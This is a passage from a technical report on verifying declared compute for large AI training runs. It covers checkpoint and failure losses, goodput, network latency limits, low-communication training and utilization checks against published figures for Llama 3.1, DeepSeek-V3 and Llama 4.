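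- Uneven text lengths affected 21.4% of jobs and slowed them by 34% on average, because one text of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as much attention computation as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens.
- Python, the language that controls the training, occasionally pauses a worker for hundreds of milliseconds to free memory. In one job with 128 copies of the model, making all workers pause at the same moment improved speed by 12.6%.

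Larger jobs did not clearly lose more time to stragglers, although the calculation above suggests they should. Lin and colleagues point out that engineers watch the largest jobs more closely and optimize them better. Jobs with long texts, which lose more time to stragglers, also tended to use fewer GPUs. The calculation holds the chance of a pause constant, but developers work harder to reduce it in expensive runs.

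The 10.4% may be an underestimate. The analysis covers only 38.2% of the recorded jobs and 56.4% of their GPU-hours, partly because many recordings were unusable and partly because it excludes jobs that had restarted more than 15 times. The method also misses a slow chip that delays every micro-batch in its tensor-parallel group.

A verifier who measures step times on the real cluster should not subtract this loss again, because the measured times already include it. A short sample would often be enough, since the delays were persistent. In straggling jobs, even the 90th-percentile step was only 6% slower than the job's overall slowdown implied. A step time calculated from formulas usually excludes the loss, because the formulas assume that all workers are equally fast.

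### Failures and checkpoints

If chips fail independently, the average time between failures in a cluster is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. The same applies to other parts, such as network links. *MCCL* cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in less than half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average. Dividing five years by 100,000 gives 26 minutes.

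*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) compares this rule with 11 months of records from two Meta clusters. Jobs with 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, and jobs with 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours, a 145-fold drop that is close to the 128-fold drop the rule predicts. The paper projects an average of 1.8 hours for jobs with 16,384 GPUs.

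Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the other data needed to continue training, so that they don't have to start over after a failure. They then lose only the work done since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. Saving checkpoints also takes time, so developers must choose how often to save them.

Let δ be the time that training stops for each checkpoint, τ the time between checkpoints, M the average time between failures and R the restart time. Checkpoints take up δ/τ of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so it wastes τ/2 of work and then R. The share of time lost is approximately

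δ/τ + (τ/2 + R)/M.

More frequent checkpoints increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is lowest when its derivative with respect to τ is zero:

−δ/τ² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives τ = √(2 × δ × M).

At this interval, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work cost the same amount of time, and together they take √(2δ/M). The restarts add R/M.

Kokolis and colleagues credit this classic result to Young and Daly. It works only if the time lost to a failure is much shorter than the usual time between failures. Kokolis and colleagues' own formula for the share of productive time is slightly longer, and it came within about 5% of detailed simulations, even for jobs with 8,000 GPUs.

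### The interruptions of Llama 3

Meta reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, an average of one every 2.8 hours. Meta planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected. GPU faults, including memory faults, caused 268 of the unexpected interruptions. Only three interruptions needed significant work from engineers, and software handled the rest.

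The formula shows how much checkpoint speed matters at this rate. *MoFa* (2025), a model of training performance, gives average restart times of 141, 262 and 307 seconds for three classes of failure, which occurred in a ratio of about 3:6:1. The weighted average is 230 seconds.

| | One-minute checkpoints | Ten-second checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 18 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Time saving checkpoints | 5.5% | 2.2% |
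| Time repeating lost work | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| Time restarting | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Total lost | About 13% | About 7% |

Meta reports an effective training time of more than 90%. That is consistent with checkpoints that take ten seconds to save, but not with checkpoints that take a minute, which would lose 11% of training time even if restarts were instant.

Meta's storage was fast enough to write checkpoints quickly. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual optimizer's data at six times the size of the model's parameters. For 405 billion parameters in a 16-bit format, a checkpoint containing both would be about 5.7 TB. The storage could sustain 2 TB/s, so writing the checkpoint would take about 3 seconds at full speed.

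The 90% figure means that less than 130 hours of the 54 days were lost, so the 466 interruptions took up less than 17 minutes each on average.

### Goodput in other runs

Failures disrupted some earlier runs much more. Meta trained its 175-billion-parameter OPT model on 992 A100 GPUs and had more than 40 interruptions within two weeks, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). *ReviveMoE* (2026), citing another source, reports that 56% of OPT's training time went to dealing with failures.

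Wan and colleagues describe the system ByteDance uses to detect faults and restart jobs. In a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, goodput reached 97%. In a separate test, saving a checkpoint after every step slowed training by less than 0.9%. The system also keeps spare machines ready so that a replacement can start quickly.

Some interruptions are deliberate. A one-month mixture-of-experts run on the same cluster had 125 incidents, and in 31 of them engineers stopped the run to change code or data. Some changes made training faster, and MFU rose to 1.58 times its initial level over the run, compared with 1.25 times in the three-month run. A verifier who measured MFU near the end and applied it to the whole run would overestimate the compute.

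Other interruptions are hard to notice. *Mycroft* (2025) describes cases where training halts without an immediate alert, leaving the GPUs idle until someone discovers the problem. Wan and colleagues note that a communication time-out may take 30 or 60 minutes to reveal such a halt. They needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one case by hand.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had a goodput of 95–97%. They expect far less from ordinary synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs. They estimate that a failure would occur every 18 minutes and that restarting would take up to 10, which leaves 8 productive minutes out of 18, or 44%. Restarts are slow partly because the GPUs must set up their connections again, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with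 98,000.

Their fault-tolerant method avoids restarting the whole cluster. They divided 98,000 GPUs among 12 copies of the model. When one copy fails, the other 11 soon resume training while it restarts. The restarted copy then fetches the current parameters from a healthy copy and contributes gradients of zero until it has caught up. In their test, a failure stopped the whole cluster for about 3 minutes. The other 11 copies kept training for the remaining 7 minutes of the restart, which raises the calculated goodput to 80%.

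Both percentages depend on the figure of 18 minutes between failures. The job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one interruption every 50 minutes at the same rate. Goodput would then be about 80% with ordinary training and 93% with the fault-tolerant method. The 44% also excludes the work that a synchronous run repeats after each failure. A verifier would need the actual failure record for a cluster of this size, because the difference between 18 and 50 minutes alone changes the compute of an ordinary synchronous run by a factor of 1.8.

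Google has simulated still larger clusters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) assumes that each chip fails once a year, so one of 1.2 million chips would fail every 26 seconds. Simulated goodput was 58% when the whole cluster had to adjust after each failure, and 88% when eight groups trained independently and merged their parameters from time to time.

| Run | Chips | Goodput | Basis |
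|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 44% | Second-hand report |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | Over 90% | 54 days of training |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | Up to 97% | Three months of training |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 95–97% | Production record |
| Meta, synchronous | 100,000 | 44% | Calculation |
| Meta, fault-tolerant | 100,000 | 80% | Calculation from one test |
| Google, one group | 1.2 million | 58% | Simulation |
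| Google, eight groups | 1.2 million | 88% | Simulation |

Another way to tolerate failures is to do some of the work more than once. *SPARe* (2026) calculates how much redundancy minimizes total training time. Like recomputation, the repeated work adds hardware FLOP but no model FLOP.

### Lost time and undeclared work

Someone outside the company can see that the declared training does not account for all the chip-hours, but not why. The chips may have been idle after failures, or the developer may have used them to train another model. Even direct evidence that the chips were busy would not prove that they trained another model, because chips are also busy when they repeat training steps lost in a failure.

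In the earlier example, 16,384 H100s running for 60 days at an MFU of 40% and full goodput would perform 3.4 × 10^25 model FLOP. To explain the suspicious declaration of 9 × 10^24 by lost time alone, the developer would have to claim a goodput of 27%, much worse than even OPT's. But if the developer also claims an MFU of 25%, the value in the example with full recomputation and no overlap, a goodput of 43% is enough. The developer could therefore explain a declaration below the European threshold by combining two claims that each have a precedent.

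Smaller gaps also matter. At an MFU of 40%, this cluster delivers 2.4 × 10^24 more FLOP at 97% goodput than at 90%. A developer could use that compute to train a sizeable second model and attribute the missing time to ordinary failures.

Some chips may never have taken part in the run. The Llama 3 cluster had 24,000 GPUs, but Meta used at most 16,000 of them for pre-training. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 servers, with four more kept as spares. A verifier who used the cluster size as N would overestimate Llama 3's compute by 50% and K2's by about 7%.

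### Logs that could support a claim of lost time

Every restart shows up in the training log. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reconstructs the progress of large runs from the start and end time of each submission and its first and last step number. If one submission ended at step 5,240 and the next began at step 5,100, the run repeated 140 steps. At 10.8 seconds per step, repeating them took about 25 minutes. The gap between the two submissions shows how long the restart took. The developer's checkpoint times should agree with these numbers. Deliberate rollbacks look the same in the log. For example, ByteDance's engineers sometimes repeat a few steps to check that new code gives identical results.

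The cause of an interruption needs separate evidence. Meta's research clusters ran automatic health checks on each server every five minutes. Kokolis and colleagues attributed a job's failure to hardware if a check detected a fault during the job's last ten minutes or within five minutes after it ended. Fewer than 1% of successful jobs had a failed check, so a failed check around the time a job fails is reasonably good evidence of a hardware cause. An error message alone is weaker evidence, because a time-out during an all-reduce, for example, may come from a broken link, a software bug or one process that was still loading data.

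Failure rates from other clusters are only a rough guide. On one of Meta's clusters, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year. Some increases came from new health checks that detected faults the old ones had missed. Repair records can help check a declared failure rate. The cluster with nearly three times as many failures also replaced its GPUs about three times as often. A supplier may have its own record of these replacements.

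Claims about stragglers require recordings of individual steps, like those that Lin and colleagues used. Communication logs can also identify the slow machine. Meta's tool looks for the GPUs that spend the least time in collective operations, because the last GPU to join doesn't have to wait for the others. But these records may not last. Llama 3's communication recorder overwrote old entries, and the newer tool holds its data temporarily in the servers' memory. A developer who plans to rely on this data has to save it during the run.

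The verifier can also check whether the claimed losses are plausible. If a developer with Llama 3's interruption rate claimed to have lost half its time, it would have lost an average of 83 minutes per interruption. The restart times in the log should then be several times longer than those at Meta or ByteDance.

A training log that ends at 14:00 and resumes at 15:30 proves only that this run was not training in between. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, could have given the working chips to another job during that time. To tell lost time from undeclared work, the verifier needs the scheduler's records for every chip in the cluster, including chips the developer says were idle or under repair.

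## How the network limits the size of a run

Adding chips speeds up a training run only if the chips can exchange data quickly enough. When a run exceeds a certain size, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and past a much larger size, no number of extra chips would finish the run on time. A verifier could reject a declared run above the larger size without knowing anything about the cluster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated both sizes in 2024.

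### A model of very large runs

The simplified network is a stack of blocks that each multiply their input by two large matrices in turn. It leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens and small operations such as normalization, because large matrix multiplications make up most of a transformer's arithmetic.

The user chooses a total amount of compute and a duration, usually three months. The program works out the shape of the model from the compute. It uses 20 training tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla scaling ratio, which is meant to get the most capability from a given amount of compute. Further rules set the number of blocks and the batch size.

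The program then looks for the smallest cluster that can finish in time. For each cluster size, it tries every way of dividing the chips among data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, and every way of assigning these to the links inside and between servers. It keeps the fastest layout. At large scale, the fastest layouts increase all kinds of parallelism together. Doubling each of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism makes the cluster eight times as large, but the traffic from each grows far less than eightfold.

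The model assumes that chips never fail or recompute anything, that experts receive equal shares of the tokens, and that most communication other than the gradient exchange can overlap with computation. These assumptions are generous, so real runs should do worse than the model predicts.

### Why extra chips stop helping

A larger batch would let the run use more chips. But the gradient from a batch is an estimate, and beyond a certain number of tokens, called the critical batch size, a more precise estimate hardly reduces the number of steps the run needs. Data parallelism and pipeline micro-batches both divide the batch, so the critical batch size limits both.

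Once the batch can't grow any further, adding chips shrinks the matrices that each one multiplies. Multiplying two d-by-d matrices takes d³ multiplications but moves only about 3d² numbers to and from memory, so arithmetic shrinks faster than memory traffic as the matrices get smaller. In 8-bit formats, an H100 can do about 300 multiplications and as many additions in the time it takes to move one byte, so its own memory limits its speed when the matrices are less than about 900 numbers wide.

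Bandwidth between servers has a similar effect. With tensor parallelism, the arithmetic on a square piece of a weight matrix grows with the square of its width, but the traffic grows in proportion to the width. For a server with eight H100s, the piece must be about 26,000 numbers wide before the computation takes as long as sending the traffic.

A cluster limited by bandwidth still gets faster with more chips, because each chip adds its own links. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization in this case to fall only with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Latency is a harder limit because, once it determines the length of a step, doubling the number of chips halves utilization and saves no time.

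### The latency limit

Some training operations must run in sequence, because each block uses the output of the block before it and each training step uses the parameters from the step before. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives the limit on the size of a run from these two dependencies.

Let P be the number of parameters, K the number of tokens in a batch, l the number of blocks and T the duration of the run. With 20 tokens per parameter, the run takes 20P/K steps. Each block performs two matrix multiplications in sequence in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If one multiplication and the exchange that follows it take at least t_min, a step takes at least 4 × l × t_min. All the steps must fit into the run, so

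20P/K × 4 × l × t_min ≤ T,

which gives

P ≤ K × T / (80 × l × t_min).

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set t_min at 9 microseconds. They measured about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest multiplications on an A100, and network delays are about as long. With 100 blocks, a step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a 90-day run allows about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is enough to train a model with 430 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. The total compute is 6 × P × 20P = 120P², or about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

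Today's runs are far from this limit. In training Falcon-180B, a typical matrix multiplication would have taken an A100 about a millisecond at full utilization, roughly 100 times the latency.

### Where utilization starts to fall

The limit of 2 × 10^31 FLOP applies to a developer who cares only about speed and leaves most chips idle. A pipeline with l stages needs about 2l micro-batches to keep all the chips busy. Each chip performs six multiplications per micro-batch, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 12 × l × t_min, three times as long as before. The largest model that can be trained in time then has a third of the parameters and needs a ninth of the compute, or about 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP.

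With ordinary links between servers, bandwidth lowers the limit further. Given the memory and network speeds of a server with eight H100s, the smallest multiplication that keeps it fully occupied takes about 104 microseconds. Using this time instead of 9 microseconds reduces the limit to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

The full simulator gives similar results. The table shows the compute at which utilization in a three-month run falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

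| Hardware | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| H100, all latencies a tenth as long | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| H100, NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

The H100 has a lower limit on run size than the older A100 because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network bandwidth. A specialized network that extends NVLink across many servers raises the limit to between 10^29 and 10^30 FLOP. Larger runs also require lower latency, which Epoch AI notes has improved more slowly than any other relevant hardware measure since 2017.

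Epoch AI also offers the simulator as an interactive tool. Users enter the specifications of a chip and the bandwidth and latency at each level of the network. The tool counts data in both directions, so a link that carries 50 GB/s each way must be entered as 100 GB/s.

Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could have been in 2012 with Nvidia's GTX 580, a gaming card with 3 GB of memory. It found that a three-month run could have reached 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, at over 80% of peak utilization. The run would have required 16 million cards, at a cost of about $5 billion. Epoch AI guessed several of the card's specifications, including its latencies, but the example suggests that cost would have limited such a run long before the network did.

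### What moves the limits

In the closed formula, the maximum compute grows with the square of the duration, so a one-month run would lose utilization at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Training on more tokens per parameter lowers the limit, because the same compute takes more steps. The limit is about half as high at about 39 tokens per parameter, the ratio implied by the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

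The least certain assumption is how fast the critical batch size grows with compute. Maximum compute also grows with the square of K/l, the ratio of batch size to depth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of compute, which roughly cancels the growth in depth. Measurements DeepSeek published in 2024 suggest growth closer to the cube root. With cube-root growth, utilization in the simulator stays high until 3 × 10^33 FLOP, 150,000 times the main estimate. Epoch AI gives 3 × 10^30 FLOP for a growth rate between the two.

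The best depth for a model is also poorly understood. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred their rule for depth from the models in the original Chinchilla research, which did not test whether those depths were the best choice. If wide, shallow models work nearly as well as deeper ones, developers could train much larger models before latency became a problem.

The main estimate is therefore only a rough order of magnitude, but it is still far above any run so far. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known run had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and that the compute of the largest runs was growing four to five times a year. If growth continued at that rate, the largest run by late 2026 would have used around 10^27 FLOP, though this is only an extrapolation. That amount is about a twentieth of the compute at which an H100 cluster would begin to lose utilization in a three-month run, and about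 1/20,000 of the latency limit.

The cap thus rules out no publicly known declaration. Meta's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B is about 500 times below even the point where utilization starts to fall. Counting chips would also expose an impossible declaration much sooner. At an MFU of 40% in a 16-bit format, 10^28 FLOP in 90 days would take more than 3 million H100s, so a developer with fewer could not have done it on any network.

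Under the model, a developer with a good layout and three months to train should not lose much utilization merely because a run is large, as long as it is below 10^28 FLOP. So the size of such a run alone would not explain a declaration low enough to imply an MFU of 11%.

### Training with rare exchanges

All these limits assume that every copy of the model exchanges gradients at every step. Developers can instead let groups of chips train separately for many steps and then combine the results.

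A model with 100 billion parameters in a 16-bit format occupies 200 GB. If many groups of chips train it together, each connected to the others at 100 gigabits per second (12.5 GB/s), an all-reduce moves almost twice that amount over each group's link, which takes about 32 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds, exchanging gradients after every step would leave the chips waiting most of the time. If the groups exchange data only once every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds between exchanges, and each exchange adds only about 0.6% to the training time.

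DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) is a method of this kind from Google. Each group starts from the same parameters and trains its own copy on its own share of the data, usually for tens or hundreds of steps. It then calculates how much its parameters have changed. The groups average these changes, and an outer optimizer applies the average to the shared parameters as if it were a gradient, with momentum carried over from earlier rounds. Every group then continues from the result.

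This changes the training itself, because each group follows a slightly different path between exchanges. The model could end up worse than one trained on the same number of tokens with ordinary data parallelism. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, with exchanges every 30 steps. The table shows the change in loss, the model's error in predicting held-out text, compared with ordinary data parallelism.

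| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

For models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, the researchers searched for the best settings at each size, and the penalty shrank steadily as models grew. For the two largest models, they used settings predicted from the smaller ones. With four groups, the penalty was no longer shrinking at 10 billion parameters, so the table doesn't show that it would vanish in a much larger model.

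On the fitted curve for ordinary training, a 0.3% higher loss corresponds to about 6% less compute, and the 1.1% penalty with eight groups corresponds to about 20% less. DiLoCo uses the same number of operations as ordinary training, so a developer who used it would declare the same compute for a slightly worse model.

Even with a single group, which saves no traffic, DiLoCo's outer optimizer achieved a lower loss than ordinary training at every model size tested. DiLoCo also worked well with larger batches, and its best batch size grew faster with the number of parameters than in ordinary training. If that continued far beyond the sizes tested, batch size would grow faster than depth, and the limits Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated would rise. Latency within each group would still matter, because every group has to work through the blocks in order at every step.

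Charles and colleagues also simulated how much bandwidth between groups a developer would need. For Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model, with a step time of 26 seconds, ordinary data parallelism needs 126.5 gigabits per second for the chips to spend half their time computing. With an exchange every 100 steps, 2 gigabits per second is enough. In their experiments with smaller models, loss rose as exchanges became rarer, although less so for larger models.

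### Groups that don't wait for one another

In the original DiLoCo, all groups still have to stop and exchange results at the same time, so a slow or broken group delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes this requirement, which is how it achieved the higher goodput in Google's simulated failures.

Each group sends its parameters to a central program in 24 fragments, one per step, while it continues training. The program merges whatever fragments have arrived and gives more weight to groups that have processed more tokens. It can proceed with a single group, but it waits briefly for others if waiting won't delay any group. A group that has been offline catches up by copying the current state from a healthy group.

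A dense model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with eight independent groups and 70.1 with ordinary training. Google found similarly close results for a dense model with 9 billion parameters and for mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. Training with independent groups needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

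The groups can also use different chips. In one test, Google combined two generations of its TPU chips, and the slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest before the researchers added further variation. Goodput was 84% when every group had to wait for the others and 100% when they didn't, and the models performed about equally well.

More groups can also join partway through a run. Google started with four and at times increased the number to 16, which cut training time by 38% for the same total compute. The N in the hardware formula has no single value in such a run, so a verifier would have to multiply each group's chip-hours by the speed of its chips and add up the results.

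These tests were small. The 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, around 1/300 of the European threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that start-ups have trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents over ordinary internet connections, but that these models performed worse than others of similar size. Larger developers already use several data centres for one run, as Google did for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. The distances between their sites are not public, and fast private links could let the sites exchange data frequently.

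### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

Inference, the use of a finished model, needs much less communication between groups of chips than ordinary training does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using this difference to enforce a future agreement against large training runs. Chips would have fast connections within a group of perhaps 128, but only a very slow connection to the outside. A group of that size can hold a large model and answer users' requests over the slow connection, because the text going in and out takes up little space. Groups that train together have to exchange far more data, including gradients for every parameter.

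For Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart estimate that ordinary data-parallel training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth between groups as inference. An agreement could set the bandwidth limit between the two. Inspectors could check the network equipment in person and with cameras, without seeing the developer's code, data or model. The equipment would need a mode that occasionally allows faster transfers, because loading the model at 1 megabit per second, the limit in their example, would take about 75 days.

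The limit is meant to make large training runs impractical by slowing them, perhaps by a factor of 100, but low-communication methods make that harder. Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate that rarer exchanges and compressed gradients could together reduce training traffic by a factor of 10,000. Training would then need only about 150 times as much bandwidth as inference. A limit could still work, but with a much narrower margin for error, and regulators would have to revise it as training methods improve.

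The proposal could become even less effective if developers start using most of their compute to generate training data with existing models. Much of that work is inference, which the limit deliberately allows. Declared compute can include this work, so a cluster with slow outside connections could contribute a large share of a declared total.

The same problem affects checks on ordinary declarations. If training exchanges gradients at every step, a slow link between two data centres is good evidence that they did not train one model together, and a verifier could calculate the maximum compute for each separately. The slow link is much weaker evidence if exchanges happen only every few hundred steps. Kryś and colleagues stress that these methods change how developers can use their chips but do not reduce the compute that training requires. The hardware formula therefore still gives a maximum,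 as long as the verifier counts the chips at every site that could have taken part.

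## Testing a declaration against chips, time and model size

For a few large runs, developers have published the model's size, the number of training tokens and the chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one spent on the run). A verifier can use these numbers to calculate how fast the chips must have worked, then compare that with the speed such a cluster could plausibly reach.

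### The test in four steps

1. Count the operations. Multiply 6 by the active parameters and the training tokens, and add an allowance for attention. If the declared compute is far from this count, the developer has to explain the difference first.
2. Calculate the cluster's capacity, N × L × H, which is the number of chips times the duration times the peak speed of one chip.
3. Divide the declared compute by the capacity. The result is the implied utilization, the average share of peak speed that the declaration requires.
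4. Compare the implied utilization with a plausible range. The bottom of the range is the lowest plausible MFU times the lowest plausible goodput, and the top is the highest MFU times the highest goodput.

For the 145-billion-parameter example in 16-bit formats, the formulas gave an MFU between 25% and 47%. Multiplying by a goodput of 90% to 97% gives a plausible range of about 23% to 46%. An implied utilization above 100% is impossible on any network. A value between 46% and 100% would need an explanation, such as a smaller number format. A value below 23% means the cluster did much less declared training than it could have.

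### Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, for which the formula yields 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta declares 3.8 × 10^25. The chip-hours come from Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers all three sizes of Llama 3.1. It lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest model, equivalent to 78 days on 16,384 chips. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the capacity is

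30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP,

and the implied utilization is 34.5%. A verifier who used the card's total of 39.3 million hours, which covers all three models, would get 27%.

Meta measured a higher MFU during training steps. It was 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% in the last stage, which used sequences of 131,072 tokens. Lost time explains part of the difference, since an MFU of 41% during steps and a goodput of 90% give an average MFU of 36.9%.

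The rest may come from how one counts attention. Nvidia puts the model FLOP for one training text at 2.17 × 10^16, 9% more than the simple formula gives for a text of 8,192 tokens. On that count, the whole run took 4.13 × 10^25 FLOP and the implied utilization is 37.6%. The detailed count by Erben and colleagues, 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, gives 37.0%.

That is almost exactly Meta's 41% times 90%, but the match is partly luck. Meta says only that goodput was higher than 90%. It also used smaller batches for the first 2.87 trillion tokens, almost a fifth of the run, and published speeds only for the later, larger batches.

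The cost formulas can test the MFU itself. Meta used eight-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 copies of the model on 16,384 chips. Each copy processed 16 texts of 8,192 tokens per step, without recomputation. The table assumes that a chip computes at half its peak speed and that nothing overlaps.

| Part of the step | Time |
|---|---|
| Computation | 5.03 s |
| Tensor traffic | 0.66 s |
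| Pipeline traffic | 0.17 s |
| Bubble | 0.69 s |
| Data-parallel traffic | 0.38 s |
| Whole step | 6.93 s |

The estimate for tensor traffic assumes 360 GB/s, which is 80% of the H100's one-way NVLink rate, the same share that DeepSeek achieved on its H800s. The predicted MFU is 36% if no communication is hidden and 45% if all of it is, so the measured 41% falls within the range. A goodput of 90–97% lowers the range for the whole run to 33–43%. The implied utilization falls within this range whichever of the three counts is used.

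This prediction relied on details that few developers publish, including how Meta interleaved its pipeline. With 16 stages and only 16 micro-batches, an ordinary pipeline would be idle almost half the time. Meta reduced this idle time by interleaving several groups of layers on each chip. It does not state how many, but its description fits eight groups of one layer each, so the table uses that figure. Without interleaving, the predicted MFU would be 22–26%, and a verifier who didn't know about the interleaving might have accused Meta of overstating its speed.

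The table also treats the network as uniform. Meta's cluster has eight pods of 3,072 chips each, and the links between pods provide only a seventh of full capacity. A run on 16,384 chips needs at least six pods, so the gradient exchange may have taken longer than 0.38 seconds, although chips can do much of the exchange while they compute.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. The formula gives 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP. The H800 has the same peak speeds as the H100 in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, so the maximum compute available in those chip-hours is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 16 bits and twice that in 8 bits. The implied utilization is 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak.

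Neither peak is quite right, because DeepSeek did most matrix multiplications in 8 bits but kept attention, the output layer and some smaller parts in higher precision. If a share x of the operations runs at the 8-bit peak F₈ and the rest at the 16-bit peak F₁₆, the combined peak is

F = 1 / (x/F₈ + (1 − x)/F₁₆).

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates that training took about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. If the extra 28 billion are all attention, at least 11% of the operations ran in 16 bits or more. The peak speed for this mix of precisions is then at most about 1,780 TFLOP/s, and DeepSeek's measured 385 TFLOP/s is about 22% of that.

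The simple formula implies a utilization of 34.6%, lower than the 38.9% DeepSeek measured during training steps. The whole gap comes from attention, which the simple formula omits. Including it brings the compute to 250 billion FLOP per token and the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which raises the implied utilization to 39.0%. Lost time explains none of the gap here, although it explained much of a similar gap for Llama 3.1.

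The declared total of 2.664 million chip-hours leaves no room for lost time. At DeepSeek's measured training speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 2.667 million chip-hours, slightly more than declared. The declared total also equals exactly 14.8 times 180,000, DeepSeek's figure for chip-hours per trillion tokens. DeepSeek may therefore have calculated the total from the training speed instead of adding up logged hours, in which case the agreement between hours and speed shows only that the multiplication was correct.

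The omitted time losses were probably small. At Llama 3's interruption rate per chip, a cluster of 2,048 chips would have had about 58 interruptions in 54 days. At 17 minutes each, they would have taken up a little over 1% of the time. DeepSeek also reports that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because of a failed stretch of training.

For checking the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, capacity is more useful to the verifier than utilization. These 2,048 chips could not have performed that much computation in 54 days in a 16-bit format, even at full speed. In an 8-bit format, they would have needed to sustain 53% of peak, about three times the utilization the declaration implies. If the chip count and duration are correct, pre-training almost certainly stayed below the threshold, regardless of the network.

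### Llama 4 Scout and Maverick

Meta disclosed similar figures for Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two mixture-of-experts models it released in 2025, each with 17 billion active parameters. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of notes on the models, lists about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, both taken from official model cards. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* gives the same token counts and reports that pre-training the two models used 7.38 million H100-hours in total.

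The formula gives 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick. Together they imply a utilization of 24% of the 16-bit peak, or 12% of the 8-bit peak. Scout's token count is rounded to "about 40 trillion", and if the actual count is between 35 and 45 trillion, the 16-bit figure could be between 22% and 26%.

| Run | Declared or counted FLOP | Chip-hours | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
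|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 35% | not used |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.664 million | 35% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.38 million | 24% | 12% |

Several ordinary causes could make Llama 4's figure lower. The two models also take images, and the formula may miss the operations that convert images into tokens, as well as the extra attention operations that long texts require. Sending tokens to experts on other chips, or routing them unevenly among experts, may also have slowed the chips. None of these causes can be identified from the chip-hours, so 24% is consistent with an accurate declaration but doesn't confirm it.

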